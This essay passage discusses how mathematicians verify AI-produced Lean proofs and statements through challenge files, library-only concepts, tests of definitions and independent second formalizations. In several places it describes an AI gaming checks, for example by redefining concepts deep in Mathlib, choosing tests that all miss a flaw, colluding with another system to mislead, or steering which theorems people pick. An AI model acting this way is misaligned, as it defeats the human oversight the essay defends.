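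Timothy Chow suggested setting aside the statements of ordinary lemmas in preprints, which are harder to check than those of famous conjectures. A famous conjecture has a well-known meaning, so experts can prepare its formal statement once for everybody. An ordinary lemma has no such prepared statement, and Chow thought that even with a cooperative author, an average referee would find it very hard to make sure the Lean version matches the one in the paper.

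### Preparing 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the research organization Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Fifty of the Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each translation against the original problem.

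Some problems needed a decision before anyone could write them in Lean. Where Erdős had left a question vague, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The benchmark states a separate conjecture for each number, so the AI has no answer to fill in and cannot give a circular one.

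Each AI worked in a closed environment with no network access. It could alter its own copy of Mathlib, but this would not help it, because only its Lean source file went to comparator, which ran elsewhere with a clean copy of Mathlib. To score, an AI had to prove a conjecture or its negation.

This format makes errors in the statements more dangerous in one way, because a system can disprove a statement that is accidentally false and appear to have settled the real problem. This could have happened with the early Lean version of Green's Problem 58. Normally such a statement can't mislead anyone who insists on a proof, because it can't be proved.

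The results suggest that the 68 statements have few easy loopholes. Five AI systems tried to resolve all of them with a budget of $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved three more, and Bloom wrote an informal explanation of each of the five arguments. Of the remaining 63 conjectures, 56 were still unresolved after two to five complete attempts each, counting all the runs. That many attempts would probably have exposed a misplaced bracket or a forgotten "greater than 1", but they could have missed a statement that differs from the original and is just as hard.

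An earlier experiment shows that whether a problem counts as solved can depend on which version of it is used. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 Erdős statements. It resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. In a fifth, the result depended on which meaning of "density" one chose. The other two are still open because the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant. People had fixed all 353 statements in advance, but somebody still had to work out what each proof established about the original problem.

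### Allowing only library concepts

A reader can check a statement much faster if it contains no new definitions. On 11 July 2026 Kevin Buzzard received a 12-page document containing a claimed answer, by OpenAI's model Sol, to a question Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether this also holds for finite group schemes, which are analogues of groups in algebraic geometry.

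Buzzard refused to read the document and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by Claude Fable. As he recounts in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he first checked the file for code that might damage his computer. He then took less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that it claimed a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. He then knew that the rule fails for some group scheme of order 4.

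Buzzard had good reason to prefer this to reading the prose. Earlier that week, a company's formalization tool had found a false claim that he had missed when reading an AI-written exposition.

The library-only rule excludes faulty definitions written by the AI, such as the `InfinitelyMany` in the twin prime theorem or a structure that contains its own conclusion. *Adversarial inputs*, part of a guide to writing Lean checkers, gives the example of an adversary who redefines something deep in the chain of definitions, where no referee will look. Even a flawless checker would accept the theorem, but comparing it with a challenge file that imports an official copy of Mathlib exposes the change.

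The rule doesn't prevent errors in hypotheses, quantifiers or conventional values. The theorem about matrices and their inverses and Copilot's lemma with the exponent that rounded down to 1 both used only Mathlib's terms. Someone still has to confirm that the statement makes the right claim, and Buzzard's five minutes is how long that takes a specialist in the subject who also helps maintain Mathlib. His case was also easy, because a claim that a counterexample exists needs few or no hypotheses, so little could make it vacuous.

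The rule's main drawback is that it excludes a lot of mathematics. Erdős problems are popular with AI developers partly because they are easy to state. *Accelerating mathematics* contrasts them with the Langlands program, a web of conjectures about automorphic representations, which would take an extremely long project to define in a proof assistant. The post argues that the lack of modern definitions is holding the field back. Even for the easier problems, Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting files that had not yet moved into Mathlib, according to Joseph Myers's count in the discussion that Rute started. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was more or less paying for that work, which began with facts about difficult notions such as planar graphs.

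An AI could write the missing definitions in days, but then the statements would again depend on an AI's definitions. Some projects compromise. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, for example, accepts, after careful review, problems that need "a page or so" of setup beyond Mathlib. Under its instructions, that setup goes in files that solvers aren't supposed to edit.

### Testing a new definition

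When a theorem does need a new concept, people can ask for proof that the definition behaves as it should. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023), Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz describe a way of working that makes this natural. An abstraction boundary separates the properties of an object that people use from the details of its construction. Few mathematicians care how a textbook builds the real numbers, as long as the numbers add, multiply and compare correctly and have no gaps. In "spec driven development", mathematicians rely on such boundaries to keep a large project manageable, and new boundaries emerge as they work.

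The reader may find a list of properties far easier to understand than the construction in an AI's definition. If only one object has those properties, the reader can skip the construction.

Commelin and Topaz had faced the problem themselves in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem says that certain groups, written Extⁱ, are all zero when i is at least 1. After finishing in 2022, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero always, in which case the theorem would be true and worthless. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes the folder of examples that they wrote to rule this out:

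| Concept | What the team proved about it | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form an ordered field without gaps, and any other such field is a copy of them | Any wrong definition |
| p-Banach spaces | A familiar space of sequences is one | A definition that excludes this standard case |
| Ext | Ext¹ of the integers mod n with themselves is again the integers mod n | Ext being zero everywhere |
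| Ext | It is a "universal δ-functor" that starts with the ordinary maps between two objects | Any wrong definition, if the definition of a δ-functor is right |

The third row is a standard first exercise about Ext, and it answers the joke. But a definition that gave the right answer for finite groups and zero for everything else would also pass this exercise, and the main theorem would still be trivial, because it concerns objects that aren't finite unless they are zero. The property in the last row excludes that definition because it determines Ext completely. However, Mathlib didn't define δ-functors at the time, so the team had to write that definition too, and a skeptical reader has to check it.

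A smaller example shows how a faulty definition can pass a reasonable set of tests. The middle one of three numbers is the largest of the three pairwise minimums. Here someone has left out the minimum of a and c:

```
def middle (a b c : ℕ) : ℕ := max (min a b) (min b c)

example : middle 1 2 3 = 2 := by decide
example : middle 3 2 1 = 2 := by decide
example : middle 1 3 2 = 2 := by decide
```

The definition passes all three tests. It also satisfies two general properties, that the result is always one of the three inputs and that it equals b whenever a ≤ b ≤ c. But `middle 2 1 3` returns 1 instead of 2, and the definition fails whenever the smallest number comes second.

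The fix is to require that swapping the first two inputs, or the last two, never changes the result. Together with the rule for a ≤ b ≤ c, this leaves only one possible function, because such swaps can sort any three numbers. A reader can ask for a proof that no other function meets the requirements, as with the earlier sorting specification.

It also matters who chooses the tests. If someone tests the definition on three different numbers in random order, the fault shows up a third of the time. The chance that every test misses it is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, with three such tests and about 2 percent with ten. If the AI that wrote the definition also picks the tests, it can choose a thousand that all miss the fault. Another person or system should therefore write the tests, preferably before seeing the definition.

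In Rute's thread, Myers points out that it can take fewer lemmas to be confident that a definition means what it should than to make the definition convenient for proving significant results. But when an AI has just invented a concept, there may be nobody who knows what it should mean. A list of properties could determine the concept completely and still describe something other than what its name suggests.

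### Formalizing the same request twice

Rute suggested another approach for proofs that come without a challenge file. Someone writes their own statement of the theorem, without copying from the solution, and then uses the solution to prove it. If this works, the new statement can serve as the challenge, and nobody needs to study the AI's wording. This approach is practical when the theorem is easy enough to state.

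In July 2026 mathematicians got something similar without planning it. The Jacobian conjecture is, roughly, that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample, found with Claude Fable, and Lean versions appeared the same day. By 21 July Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had written an independent version in Isabelle, described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Their version uses its own definition of a polynomial inverse and extends the counterexample to every dimension above three, but does not cover two dimensions.

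A mistake with Lean's syntax or a surprising convention in Mathlib is unlikely to have an exact equivalent in Isabelle, so a second version in another system that agrees with the first is good evidence against such errors. But people have to judge whether the two versions agree, since neither program can directly process the other's theorem. Both versions are also based on the same conjecture, so a condition missing from its usual wording could be missing from both.

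The corrections in Formal Conjectures suggest how often two translators might share a mistake. Of the 291 corrections, 39 concerned faults in the English, such as an unstated convention. Two translators who faithfully follow the same faulty sentence will both produce a wrong formal statement. Another 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean represents something, and two AI systems with similar training might well share those misunderstandings.

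Suppose two systems each get 20 percent of statements wrong, and we keep only the statements on which they agree. If they share only the errors caused by faults in the English, about 4 percent of the statements we keep are wrong, and people have to settle disagreements on nearly a third of all statements. If they also share the errors caused by misunderstanding Lean, about 12 percent of the statements we keep are wrong, and people have to settle disagreements on about a fifth. These figures assume that the two systems never make the same mistake by coincidence and that we can always tell whether they agree. They also assume that the errors are honest, since two systems trying to mislead readers in the same direction could agree on every statement.

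The comparison should come before anyone has a proof, because any two theorems are provably equivalent. Otherwise, it should apply to definitions, where agreement on every input is informative.

### When the AI also picks the question

How much these procedures help depends on who decided what to prove:

| Procedure | A person fixed the statement | The AI translated a request | The AI proposed the theorem and its concepts |
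|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge file and comparator | Stops the AI from changing anything | Helps once a person has approved the translation | Shows only that the proof fits the AI's own statement |
| Library concepts only | Makes the person's own slips easier to find | Removes faulty definitions but not faulty hypotheses | Rules out new concepts, good and bad |
| Tests of definitions | Catch the person's slips | Catch departures from a known concept | Cover only what somebody thinks to expect |
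| Second formalization | Catches the person's slips | Catches errors that the translators don't share | Has only the AI's summary to work from |

When the AI proposes the theorem, every procedure has less information to use, because nobody had an intended meaning to compare the statement with.

A rule that only people may write statements would keep the AI out of the part of the work where researchers most want help. Much of what people hope to get from AI mathematics is new questions and ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to come up with the key lemmas in his own work than to prove them. Bob made much the same objection to Alice's provability oracle.

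A mathematician can ignore the AI's proposal, or restate the idea in Mathlib's terms, with their own definitions and a new challenge file. The AI then has to prove the mathematician's theorem. This is a strong reply to worries about wording, because restating a theorem discards the AI's names, its definitions and any trick that depended on them. Someone who can't restate the theorem has learned that they don't yet understand it.

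Restating a theorem doesn't change which idea the mathematician is working on. Suppose the AI could prove 1,000 theorems and shows ten, from which a person picks one. Narrowing 1,000 to ten takes 6.6 bits of choice, and narrowing ten to one takes 3.3, so the AI has made two-thirds of the selection. If it can predict the person's taste, it can show one theorem they will like and nine they will find dull, and so make nearly all of the selection. The engineer who saw only the three theorems in favor of program A would still have installed A after restating each of them perfectly.

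Letting people reject the AI's proposals is similarly limited, because they still can't choose options it left out. They can recover some of that choice by asking for the missing comparisons, getting proposals from several unrelated systems, or setting aside time for questions that no AI suggested. The last option takes the most effort, because people must work without the help that led them to use the AI.
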